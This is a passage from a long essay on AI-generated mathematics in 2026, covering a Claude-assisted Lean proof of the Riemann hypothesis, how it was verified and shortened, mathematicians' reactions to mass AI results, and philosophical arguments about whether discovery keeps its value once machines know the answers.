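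Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. His method used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, as Hindustan Times explains. Alpöge steered Claude towards a substitute, a chain of transformations known as theta lifts. In his note, excerpted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, about √X links for a sum over numbers up to X. He also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

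Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has set out the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the argument's central ideas, constructing objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simplified example, a whole number that is divisible by a million and lies strictly between minus a million and a million must be zero. Similar conflicts eventually lead to the estimates about primes.

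#### What the checkers certified

A program can run without errors and still not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the code might prove an easier statement with the same name or assume the very thing it should prove. So the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, made four checks. In a joint statement of 21 November, which IT之家 (2026) reprints, they declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

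They began with Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got identical copies of the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's wording exactly. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages examined the logic in an inert copy, so that any malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere.

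Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, checked the proof himself and found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. Head Topics reports that one checker took about 28 minutes and another about three and a quarter minutes. In another check, five of the files hit a step limit and passed when he raised it.

Lean's checker can catch Claude's mistakes even though both are computer programs. Claude produces its answers statistically and can make things up, whereas the checker applies a short list of rules literally. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to turn up in versions written in other programming languages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all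 the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is slightly too strong, because it is also possible, though unlikely, that people wrote the hypothesis down wrongly in Mathlib or that the axioms contradict each other. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026) reports that a graduate student who claimed to have found a fatal flaw won a large audience online, but that the experts' checks have held up.

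So people now have excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis. They are not much worse off in this respect than they were with long proofs by human authors, since, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes, no mathematician can personally check every result. Alessandro Masullo also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis, in a 940-page manuscript that appeared on the same day. He wrote it without AI, in ordinary mathematical language. Other number theorists can read it, but nobody has certified it, and Masullo says it isn't ready to submit. The code is therefore more useful to anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true.

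The certificate doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. The checkers will pass a valid proof even if it contains pointless detours, and far more than half of this one turned out to be detours. The certificate also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that Alpöge hasn't released his prompts or said how much computing he used.

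#### How long is it really?

Someone who read the original code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would finish in about 16 years if she never took a day off. She would often need more than ten seconds to work out what a line is for.

Many reports give a different measure, stating that the proof would fill 250,000 pages. The figure comes from Alpöge's note, which describes a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages as an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". On 23 November he said that the number was a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He explained that he finds enormous numbers funny, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. But in December The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave 250,000 pages as the length of the solution, and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann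 spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) described the document as real.

Alpöge has never released a draft of that length, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence. The line count is reliable, but it is a poor guide to how long a written proof would be. Formal proofs are usually longer than ordinary ones, and mathematicians call the ratio of their lengths the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody knew the factor for this proof. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist in London, guessed that mathematicians working together could get a readable version under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000.

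#### Who understands it?

As of early December 2026, apparently nobody understands the whole proof. Alpöge says he presented a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint, 2026). In a footnote, he admits that his account of Claude's part comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard also said no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

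The proof has become much shorter, though. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify it almost at once, and on 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau and others, again with Claude, released two new versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other proves the same main results in about 76,000 lines, a cut of 99.6%, so most of the original length was unnecessary. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take 26 working days instead of 16 years. A proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had already been shortened in a similar way. The rival company OpenAI published a 49-page AI proof of it in October, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could put the argument in half a page, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports.

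Several groups have tried to turn the code into ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein's guide, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but a central step still depended on 13 claims that the guide didn't prove. Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a version of 1,155 pages, and the rh-lean-roadmap project produced one of 1,687. Both fit Saha's guess fairly well. However, AI did much of the writing, and according to Root.cz, no independent human had reviewed either version in full. Siniša Slijepčević's team in Zagreb also used AI to translate the whole proof in a few days. In srednja.hr's article *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević said that reorganising the logic mattered more than putting it into words.

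The shortest account is by Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, who published six pages on 2 December with help from ChatGPT. She defines a weighted sum over primes, samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), and proves that if it stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true. This is because a single zero of the zeta function in the wrong place would make the sum swing far enough to exceed the limit.

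But Holtz doesn't prove that the sum stays below the limit. That proof, which MeteoWeb calls the hardest part of the arithmetic, remains in the Lean code along with the chain of theta lifts. The proof of the four-colour theorem was different, because Appel and Haken understood its ideas and left the repetitive work to the computer. Holtz's readers understand how the last step works, but they must take on trust the part that contains the most important new idea.

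Mathematicians have already simplified one proof before fully understanding it. When Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, Johan Commelin's team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the argument, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Scholze could at least tell them what he had been trying to do. Terence Tao uses the word "penumbra" for the insight that normally surrounds a proof, such as knowing which steps are important and why other approaches failed. People gain that insight by doing the work, but Claude did much of the work here, so readers have to reconstruct the insight as part of what Tao calls digestion.

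Nothing so far suggests that the proof needs concepts people can't form. It depends directly only on Mathlib, a library that people wrote. Tao thinks it draws on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio said it seemed to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. That is far more than most specialists know, but each part already has human experts. This supports Deutsch only weakly, because Claude learned its mathematics largely from human writing and so was never a likely source of concepts that humans can't grasp.

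### Learning from machines that taught themselves

AlphaZero is a better test because any concepts it has didn't come from people. DeepMind gave the program only the rules of chess, and it became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which later appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers searched these numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people. These were candidates for chess knowledge that people lacked but might learn.

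Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of positions illustrating several of the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and solved new positions illustrating the same concepts. One concept might involve giving up material or making an odd-looking move for a distant advantage. The grandmasters had to work out the idea from the examples, because AlphaZero couldn't explain it in words. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

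The study shows that people at the very top of a field can learn something from a machine that never studied them, but not that they can learn everything it knows. Each round had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra correct answer. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which a good imitator might find without knowing why it was good. The selection of concepts matters most for the question of whether some machine knowledge is beyond human understanding. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so any that were too hard to teach would probably have been dropped before the grandmasters saw them.

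Evidence from the board game Go covers many more people. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. The quality of human play had barely changed for decades, but it rose markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

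This is good evidence that machine knowledge can spread through a whole profession. But Shin and colleagues compared periods, not similar players with and without access to the programs, so other changes in how professionals trained may have helped. Better moves also don't prove better understanding, because a player can memorise an opening from a program. The new moves suggest that at least some players were doing more than copying old games, but they might have copied the new moves too. To test for understanding, researchers could ask players why a move was good and what they would do if a stone were somewhere else.

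Learning from a machine is also unusually easy in Go and chess, because a player can try an idea at once and may lose quickly if she has misunderstood it. Ruth may have to wait years to find out whether she has understood a theory of galaxies.

### Too much, too fast

The third obstacle is the number of results, even if none is very hard or very long. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, by Understanding AI's count. If one expert needed a month to understand each of them, the work would take her almost 59 years. A group of 59 experts could do it in a year, but by then there might be several thousand more. People as a whole would fall further behind, even though they could understand any individual result.

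No astronomer has read all of astronomy, and Ruth already relies on colleagues to understand what she doesn't. This works as long as somebody understands each part, but it would fail if machines extended results faster than anyone could understand them. There are small signs of this around the Riemann proof. On 29 November, before anyone had fully understood the original, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. According to Root.cz, the extension relied on three outside assumptions and still awaited full independent confirmation. A number theory paper from the same month, *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), already cites Alpöge's Lean theorems and Sutherland's verification files.

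Machines can also help people understand ideas that they would struggle to follow alone. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician in Australia, asks an AI to explain the new ideas in an AI-written paper before he tries to fill in the details himself. But a reader who can't follow the original may not notice when the explanation is wrong. Lean can't catch that kind of error, because it checks the proof and not a summary of why the proof works.

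The mathematician Steven Strogatz anticipated much of this in *The End of Insight* (2006), an essay for the website Edge. He worried that mathematicians were increasingly able to find out what was true without understanding why. His examples included the four-colour theorem and computer programs so unpredictable that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. He thought mathematics might become a spectator sport, and that the same would happen in physics and later in biology and the social sciences. People would have to take science on authority, as they had once taken religious dogma. Twenty years later, in a newspaper interview quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he described a more active role than a spectator's, comparing Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

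Strogatz was right about the four-colour theorem and, so far, about the Riemann hypothesis. But he treated the loss of insight as permanent. The first week of work on Alpöge's code removed more than 99% of it, and the Go players got better after the machines overtook them. Insight may only be delayed, and the length of the delay depends on whether explaining speeds up as much as discovering does.

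In *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story published in Nature in 2000, the writer Ted Chiang imagined a world where human scientists can't keep up with superior minds. These minds belong to "metahumans", people whose intelligence was enhanced before birth, and not to machines. Metahumans share their findings through direct neural transfer, which ordinary people can't receive, so human journals print only translations, often poor ones. No human scientist has submitted original research for 25 years. Some have left science, and others try to interpret the metahumans' work by studying their papers, taking apart their inventions, and scanning one of their research sites from a distance to guess what is going on inside.

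Chiang never quite says whether his scientists can't grasp the metahumans' concepts or just have too much to read and nobody willing to teach it properly. The scientists can't tell either, and they carry on because they sometimes find something, such as an invention they can understand or a result that human researchers might have missed for decades.

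## How did mathematicians react when AI began to outdo them?

Between May and October 2026, AI systems settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. Chiang's scientists had a generation to get used to being outclassed, but mathematicians had about five months. They wrote a great deal about how it felt, and their responses are the closest thing so far to a test of how people react when machines become better than they are at work they love. The test is only partial for Ruth's world, because nobody has promised mathematicians an income for life, and people still choose the problems.

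### From May to October

The first big result came in May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns dots marked on a sheet of paper and the number of pairs that are exactly one centimetre apart. Erdős thought that, however the dots were arranged, the number of such pairs would grow only very slightly faster than the number of dots. The model found arrangements in which it grows distinctly faster. Noga Alon of Princeton called this "arguably the best known problem" in its branch of geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. A week later, human researchers adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports.

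Several more followed in July. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that a publicly available model proved a fifty-year-old conjecture about networks in an hour, although its user had told it to spend at least eight. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, who would announce the Riemann proof in November, posted Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain algebraic transformations can be undone.

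That same month, Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, probably the most prestigious prize in mathematics, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. He used the publicity to announce that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would very soon become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

On 8 September OpenAI said that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours (Metz, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*). The problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether the equations that describe how fluids such as water flow can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. Anders Hansen of Cambridge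 later showed Brumfiel (2026, *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?*) that a four had become a five in the machine-checked version. The computer had therefore verified something weaker than the written proof claimed, though this doesn't necessarily make the main result wrong.

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts online. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, at an average of three hours' computing each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody had machine-checked the three withdrawn proofs.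 The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now*, counted 127 papers with a full machine check, while Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* puts the figure at 300 results. Even the lower count is more new mathematics than any department produces in a year.

### What mathematicians said they had lost

OpenAI could have handled the October release better by warning the people working on the problems, crediting the research its model built on, and holding each paper back until someone had made it readable. Losses caused by bad behaviour are weak evidence of what a world run by well-behaved machines would be like, so the losses that would have happened anyway are more relevant here.

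Many of the testimonies come from *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on the blog Proofs and Prompts, whose hosts invited mathematicians to send in their "gut feeling" about the release. Contributors chose whether to write, and mathematicians who felt indifferent had little reason to. The collection is therefore good evidence of the kinds of loss people felt, but poor evidence of how many felt them. Some contributors weren't grieving. Roman Sauer wrote that he was stunned to find his favourite trick, replacing a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in the model's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems.

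For some people the main loss was discovery. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, an essay that went viral over the summer, Kirwin Hampshire says that finding new mathematics is one way humans have reached something sacred. Even learning old theorems gives him some of this, because he is following a path that another person found. He asks whether authors would go on writing if someone were building Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, and masterpieces were coming out as fast as publishers could collect them. Better behaviour by the companies wouldn't make him less unhappy, because he already assumes that the machines' proofs are beautiful and clearly explained. He says he is describing the worst case rather than making a prediction.

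Tasmin Chu, whose complaint Daily Maverick summarises, mourned the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favourite problem, rather than the answer itself. The problem is about percolation (how things spread through random networks). Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, made a similar point when he said that nobody can unhear a spoiler. Chu could in principle leave the proof unread and carry on thinking, but her colleagues would be discussing it, and she would know that the answer existed. In August, writing as tasmin in *Mathematicians need to act*, she had also described her shock and anger over a famous question in group theory that she had never directly worked on.

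A mathematician can make a discovery without having priority, which means being the first to find it. She may work out a proof on her own and then learn that a rival published it last year. Steven Strogatz, who according to Daily Maverick broke down in several interviews, said that mathematicians were losing the chance to be a hero, the first person to crack a problem and explain it to the world. A machine that solves the problem first takes that chance away. Wounded pride is presumably part of the reaction, as Revue21's *Maths et IA* suggests, though the article doesn't attribute the whole protest to it.

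Mathematicians may also care about being first more than most people do. Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, says in *Slow Maths* (2026) that before AI arrived, the profession had already turned colleagues into heroes, given ever larger prizes to a few people and rushed to publish. David Bessis jokes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that under the profession's unwritten rules, explaining mathematics counts against a person and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Nurses and gardeners don't need to be the first to do anything, so their reactions to superhuman machines could be much milder than mathematicians' reactions, or at least about something else.

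Others had lost years of shared work. Matt Zaremsky and his colleagues had spent four years on one conjecture, making about one breakthrough a year. He compared it to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton until a trillion-dollar company blew up the site, handed over the bones and drove away. Alain Valette said that the questions behind 46 years of his career had gone. Companies could have made this less painful. James Maynard told NPR that the Navier–Stokes episode might have been a wonderful demonstration of people and AI working together, but human decisions had made it a "scrappy, messy battle".

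But a company that left a group's problem alone could protect it only if everyone else did the same. According to Peter Woit's blog post *Slopocalypse*, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked the companies before October to stop trying out advanced problems on their unreleased models. That might have given mathematicians more time, but a public model settled the conjecture about networks in July, so any customer could have done it. Steven Boykey Sidley argues in Daily Maverick that if OpenAI hadn't solved the October problems, another company's model would have. He seems to be right that the problems would have been solved anyway, but the shock of losing hundreds of them in one night seems to have been avoidable.

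The shock was worst for Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* reports that the release answered 16 questions he had worked on for years, and that he cried so hard he woke his daughter. It solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. By late November, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), he was saying that anyone would cry when their house was destroyed, but that they could still build another one just as beautiful. He now hopes that mathematicians will do more to share what they know with other scientists, teachers and the public. His outlook has already changed somewhat in seven weeks, but nobody knows how he will feel in ten years.

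Careers are at risk as well, particularly for the young. Tristan Humbert was applying for research jobs and spent the morning after the release rewriting a plan that had become obsolete. Chu had a grant proposal due the following week. A few days' warning would have spared them some panic, but it wouldn't have eased Hampshire's fear that nobody will pay people to prove theorems once machines do it better. Older mathematicians admit that their position is easier. A 58-year-old number theorist on leave at Axiom Math, the company that extended the Riemann proof, writes in elDiarioAR's *Por qué no voy a dejar las matemáticas* that he is staying in mathematics but can't reassure a beginner. Distress about careers should count for less in judging Ruth's world, since she keeps her salary.

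Credit depends much more on how companies behave. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covers complaints about ten results that OpenAI announced in August. The results drew on recent human papers that the first announcement didn't cite. A company can fix that with proper citations, but they won't solve the whole problem, because someone else may now turn an idea mentioned in a lecture into a finished proof within hours. The Week reports that some researchers have stopped listing open questions at the end of their papers in case bots collect them. If this caution continues, mathematicians will lose some of their shared work.

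Nobody understood these solutions before the machines found them, so people missed the understanding they would have gained by working them out themselves. Tao told Metz that using AI to solve such problems is like having machines lift the weights for you at the gym. He said in a post quoted in AFP's *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* that the problem gets solved, but "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed".

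How much mathematicians lose depends on the result. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney compares two results in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. He says mathematicians quickly understood the Jacobian counterexample, which showed them that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, AI made enormous progress on Hadamard matrices (square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places), but mathematicians had no clue how it had done so. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that the ideas in the AI proofs she has examined are hard to find, because companies train their models to find answers and not to help people understand them. Better papers would therefore recover much of what is lost, though someone who reads even the best paper still hasn't done the work of finding the proof.

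### The mathematicians who were less worried

Understanding AI's reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress and was surprised by how many were optimistic, at least about the near future. Yu Deng, another of the new Fields medallists, expected people to supply the theories and AI to supply the technical details. As the AI improved, he said, mathematicians would redefine what counted as a detail. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, used to risk reading 500 pages of a textbook before finding out whether it was useful, and now he uses AI to go straight to the part he needs. Tsimerman thought that optimists of this kind kept revising their predictions about AI's limits. People had said that AI would never do mathematics at all, then that it would do only contest problems, and now that it would never invent theories.

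These interviews took place before Navier–Stokes and the October release, so some of the 20 may have changed their minds. But other mathematicians have kept defending the tools. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but forbid it to prove the main theorem. He says AI has finally got him to do something with years of notes he had put aside. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" at this stage of his career, but worries about what mathematicians need to protect before it's too late.

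In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) criticises a group that condemned the October release because mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". He imagines the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange formulas. This is a good reply to that complaint, since a theorem can be worth having even if nobody asked for it. But the comparison is limited, because Ramanujan came to Cambridge and worked with Hardy for years, and he didn't answer all of Hardy's other questions at once.

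Sergiu Klainerman, who studies the mathematics of black holes, makes the most developed case for optimism in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He thinks people despair because they believe the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions, and his ideas transformed algebra. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman therefore sees proofs as a way of checking discoveries, and thinks the creative work lies in finding concepts and deciding which questions matter.

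His own experience fits this. He and his collaborators have proved a result about the stability of black holes in papers that total well over 2,000 pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows what is really going on. He would welcome a machine that handled the technical work. He calls OpenAI's October release "hostile". He wants universities and research funders to set up a consortium that would give mathematicians powerful AI without exposing their unpublished ideas. He also calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralise the young.

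A prediction can be demoralising and still be right. Klainerman's case depends on machines remaining poor at inventing concepts. He argues that they learn from finished texts, which leave out the imagination that produced them. That is a reason to doubt language models, but AlphaZero found new chess ideas without studying any human games. Klainerman would answer that it did so within a framework people had designed, and it's true that no AI has yet produced anything like Galois's theory. In any case, his essay offers little comfort to Ruth. He says that people who worry about their place in a world where machines surpass them have already accepted the premise he disputes. The machines in Ruth's world are better than people at concepts as well as proofs, so people would no longer be needed for the work he wants to keep for them.

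### Rewarding digestion

Tao agrees with much of what Klainerman says about understanding, but he is less confident about the machines' limits and proposes changing what mathematicians get credit for. Apoorva Panidapu explains in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that Tao divides the work into three stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and then people *digest* it. AI can speed up the first two because both address a clear question, whether the statement is true. Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced". A mathematician of 45 years' standing, writing in Nautilus, describes it as absorbing a proof, simplifying it and connecting it to the rest of mathematics.

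A doctoral student might earn a degree by taking a proof that nobody understands and explaining it to other mathematicians and scientists. A column in Mint suggests giving more credit and funding to teaching, exposition and shared databases. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026). He argues that the product of mathematics was always human understanding and theorems were only what was left over, so people who mourn the theorems should worry about losing understanding instead.

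This is partly right. A machine can write a better explanation than a person can, but it can't understand it for Ruth, just as it can't exercise for her. Rewarding mathematicians for digesting what the machines have found would also give young ones a living, at least while universities and governments want people who understand it.

It wouldn't restore discovery or priority, though. Hampshire had considered the idea and hated it, comparing it to telling an author that she may never write again but is welcome to comment on other people's books. Giovanni Mongardi of Bologna, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, imagined his colleagues becoming priests who interpret a machine god for everyone else. What they report is hard to reconcile with the objection Collas might make, that they are clinging to the residue. Hampshire seems to miss finding theorems, even though he expects to have more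 of them than he could ever read.

### Why chess survived

Chess players have faced something similar since 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. According to an essay in Nautilus, more people now play chess than ever before, Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and grandmasters use unbeatable programs as coaches. The essay compares this with running. A fast car could cover the marathon distance in about 12 minutes, a tenth of the time Sebastian Sawe took to win in London, but nobody thinks less of him for it.

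Chess clearly survived defeat by a machine, but computers may not deserve much credit for its growth. The pandemic, online streaming and a hit television series all brought in new players, and membership figures include the accounts of people who no longer play.

Mathematicians may find it harder to recover than chess players did, because once someone proves a theorem, nobody else can be the first to settle it. Chess players can start a new game the next day, and the existence of a stronger program doesn't settle which of them will win. Tournament organisers can also ban computers and search the players for phones. Mathematicians could agree to leave a problem to human beings, but one outsider with an AI subscription could solve it before they do.

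Some mathematics is more like a game. Teenagers enjoy solving contest problems even though the people who set them already know the answers. In *Why I became a professional mathematician*, Frank Vallentin (2026) remembers finding even routine exercises relaxing as a schoolboy. Machines don't threaten pleasures like these. A commenter on Hampshire's essay pointed out that chess had survived and that machines were helping people discover more in it. But Hampshire had already acknowledged that people could still do mathematics for fun in the evenings, and this hadn't consoled him.

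The survival of Go did not console Lee Sedol, who retired in November 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an opponent nobody could beat. He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. Most amateurs had never expected to be the best at Go and could carry on much as before.

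## Is it still worth finding something out if a machine already knows it?

In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him a choice between all truth, held in the right hand, and the lasting drive to look for it, held in the left, on condition that he would always go wrong. He said he would humbly choose the left, because pure truth was for God alone. In the translation on Quotewise, he says that searching extends a person's powers, while possession makes people "passive, indolent, and proud". Lessing was then arguing with Lutheran theologians about whether the Gospels contradict each other over the Resurrection, and he had little patience with people who were sure they had the truth.

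The bargain is strange, because a doctor with a dying patient ought to take the right hand, and someone who knows she will never find the truth can hardly go on trying to find it. Lessing's reasons better support a search that sometimes succeeds. But God knows everything in this story whichever hand Lessing picks, so Lessing evidently thought a search could be worthwhile when someone else already had all the answers. Ruth, the astronomer in the machine-run world, is in a similar position, except that her machines will tell her the answers if she asks.

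Whether they have spoiled her research depends on what she wanted from it. She might have wanted somebody, no matter who, to know why galaxies rotate as they do. She might have wanted to be the first to know, or to work it out for herself, or to understand it. A successful scientist usually gets all of these together, but a person can get some without the others. A beachcomber who picks up a new kind of fossil may be the first to find it and understand nothing about it. A student with a good textbook can understand evolution without having discovered it or worked it out.

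If Ruth only wanted somebody to know the answer, the machines have given her that. Much of a discovery's value doesn't depend on who made it, since a cure works whoever found it. But an unconscious machine may not know anything, and may only store truths as an unread book does. If so, and if it matters that some mind knows how the universe works, people would still have to learn what the machines have found. That would give Ruth a reason to read their findings, though not a very personal one, because someone else could read them instead.

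### Being first

When a machine discovers something before people do, the only thing they lose by definition is the chance to be first. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay published on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog in August 2025, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes what losing that chance would mean to him. He grew up thinking of discovery as one of the best things a person could do with a life. About once a week since ChatGPT came out, he has had a fit of dread at the thought that everyone may lose their job. One of his childhood heroes was the explorer Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and wrote that he had got there "without the reward of priority". Lederman fears that machines will soon make the remaining intellectual discoveries before people can.

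Lederman then argues against his own fear. If discovery were valuable in its own right, losing it might be irreparable. But if people learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, they wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he was still the one who saved all those patients. Lederman concludes that the value of a discovery lies in what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding, or the solution to a practical problem.

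The example works partly because the alien kept quiet. If it had left a supply of penicillin in every hospital, Fleming's work would have saved nobody, and people might well think that his life had lost something. In Ruth's world, the machines' findings are available to everyone. So even if Lederman has shown that being first doesn't matter in itself, Ruth has also lost the chance to do good by her discoveries, as Fleming did, and keeps only the joy and the understanding.

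A discovery with no practical use is a better test of whether being first matters. If a mathematician proved a beautiful but useless theorem that an alien had proved long before, most people probably wouldn't think less of her life either. Someone who thinks being first matters could reply that people still think of her as the first *human* to prove it, and that she was never competing with aliens. Perhaps mathematicians needn't compete with machines either. One commenter on Lederman's essay points out that people will remember the first human on Mars, even though robots landed there earlier. But the first person on Mars has to go there, while the first person to know a machine's theorem may only have read it. Mathematicians who still wanted to compete to be the first human to prove a theorem would have to agree not to look at the machine's proof.

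Lederman thinks losing service, meaning work that meets other people's needs, is more serious than losing discovery, because he regards service as clearly good in itself. But he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease and need because nobody is left to rescue. He compares what he feels to grief for the dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The old people there have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and a name for every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures. Their grandchildren drive up and don't know the names. Yet even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, to a time when they couldn't count on a meal. It seems right that a person can reasonably grieve for something and still think the world is better without it. The mathematicians who mourned their problems in 2026 may all have been grieving for something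 real, but that wouldn't show that machines should leave mathematics alone.

In Leiter Reports' *On dreading the AI future* (2025), the philosopher Brian Leiter disputes Lederman's reading of the young Karl Marx, on which people fulfil their nature by making what others need, so that the end of needed work would be a catastrophe. Leiter replies that Marx's lasting ideal was activity that people choose for its own sake. On that view the end of necessary labour would be welcome, and the real issue is who controls the machines. Lederman answered with a passage from Marx's 1844 notes on the economist James Mill, in which a producer enjoys knowing that his work has satisfied another person's need. Leiter acknowledged the passage, but thought the view in it less plausible than the one Marx held throughout his life. The same disagreement applies to Ruth, who does astronomy because she loves it.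 That is exactly what a liberated person should do if free activity is what counts, but if meeting a need is essential, her astronomy has lost something, however much she enjoys it.

Other readers thought Lederman's worry applied only to top achievers. One asked whether a scientist is a failure for not being Einstein, or a parent for not being the best parent in history. Lederman mostly agreed, but noted that people who now make small contributions could lose those too. The important difference is that an ordinary astronomer today can measure something Einstein never measured, whereas Ruth's machines have already done everything she could do.

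### Working it out

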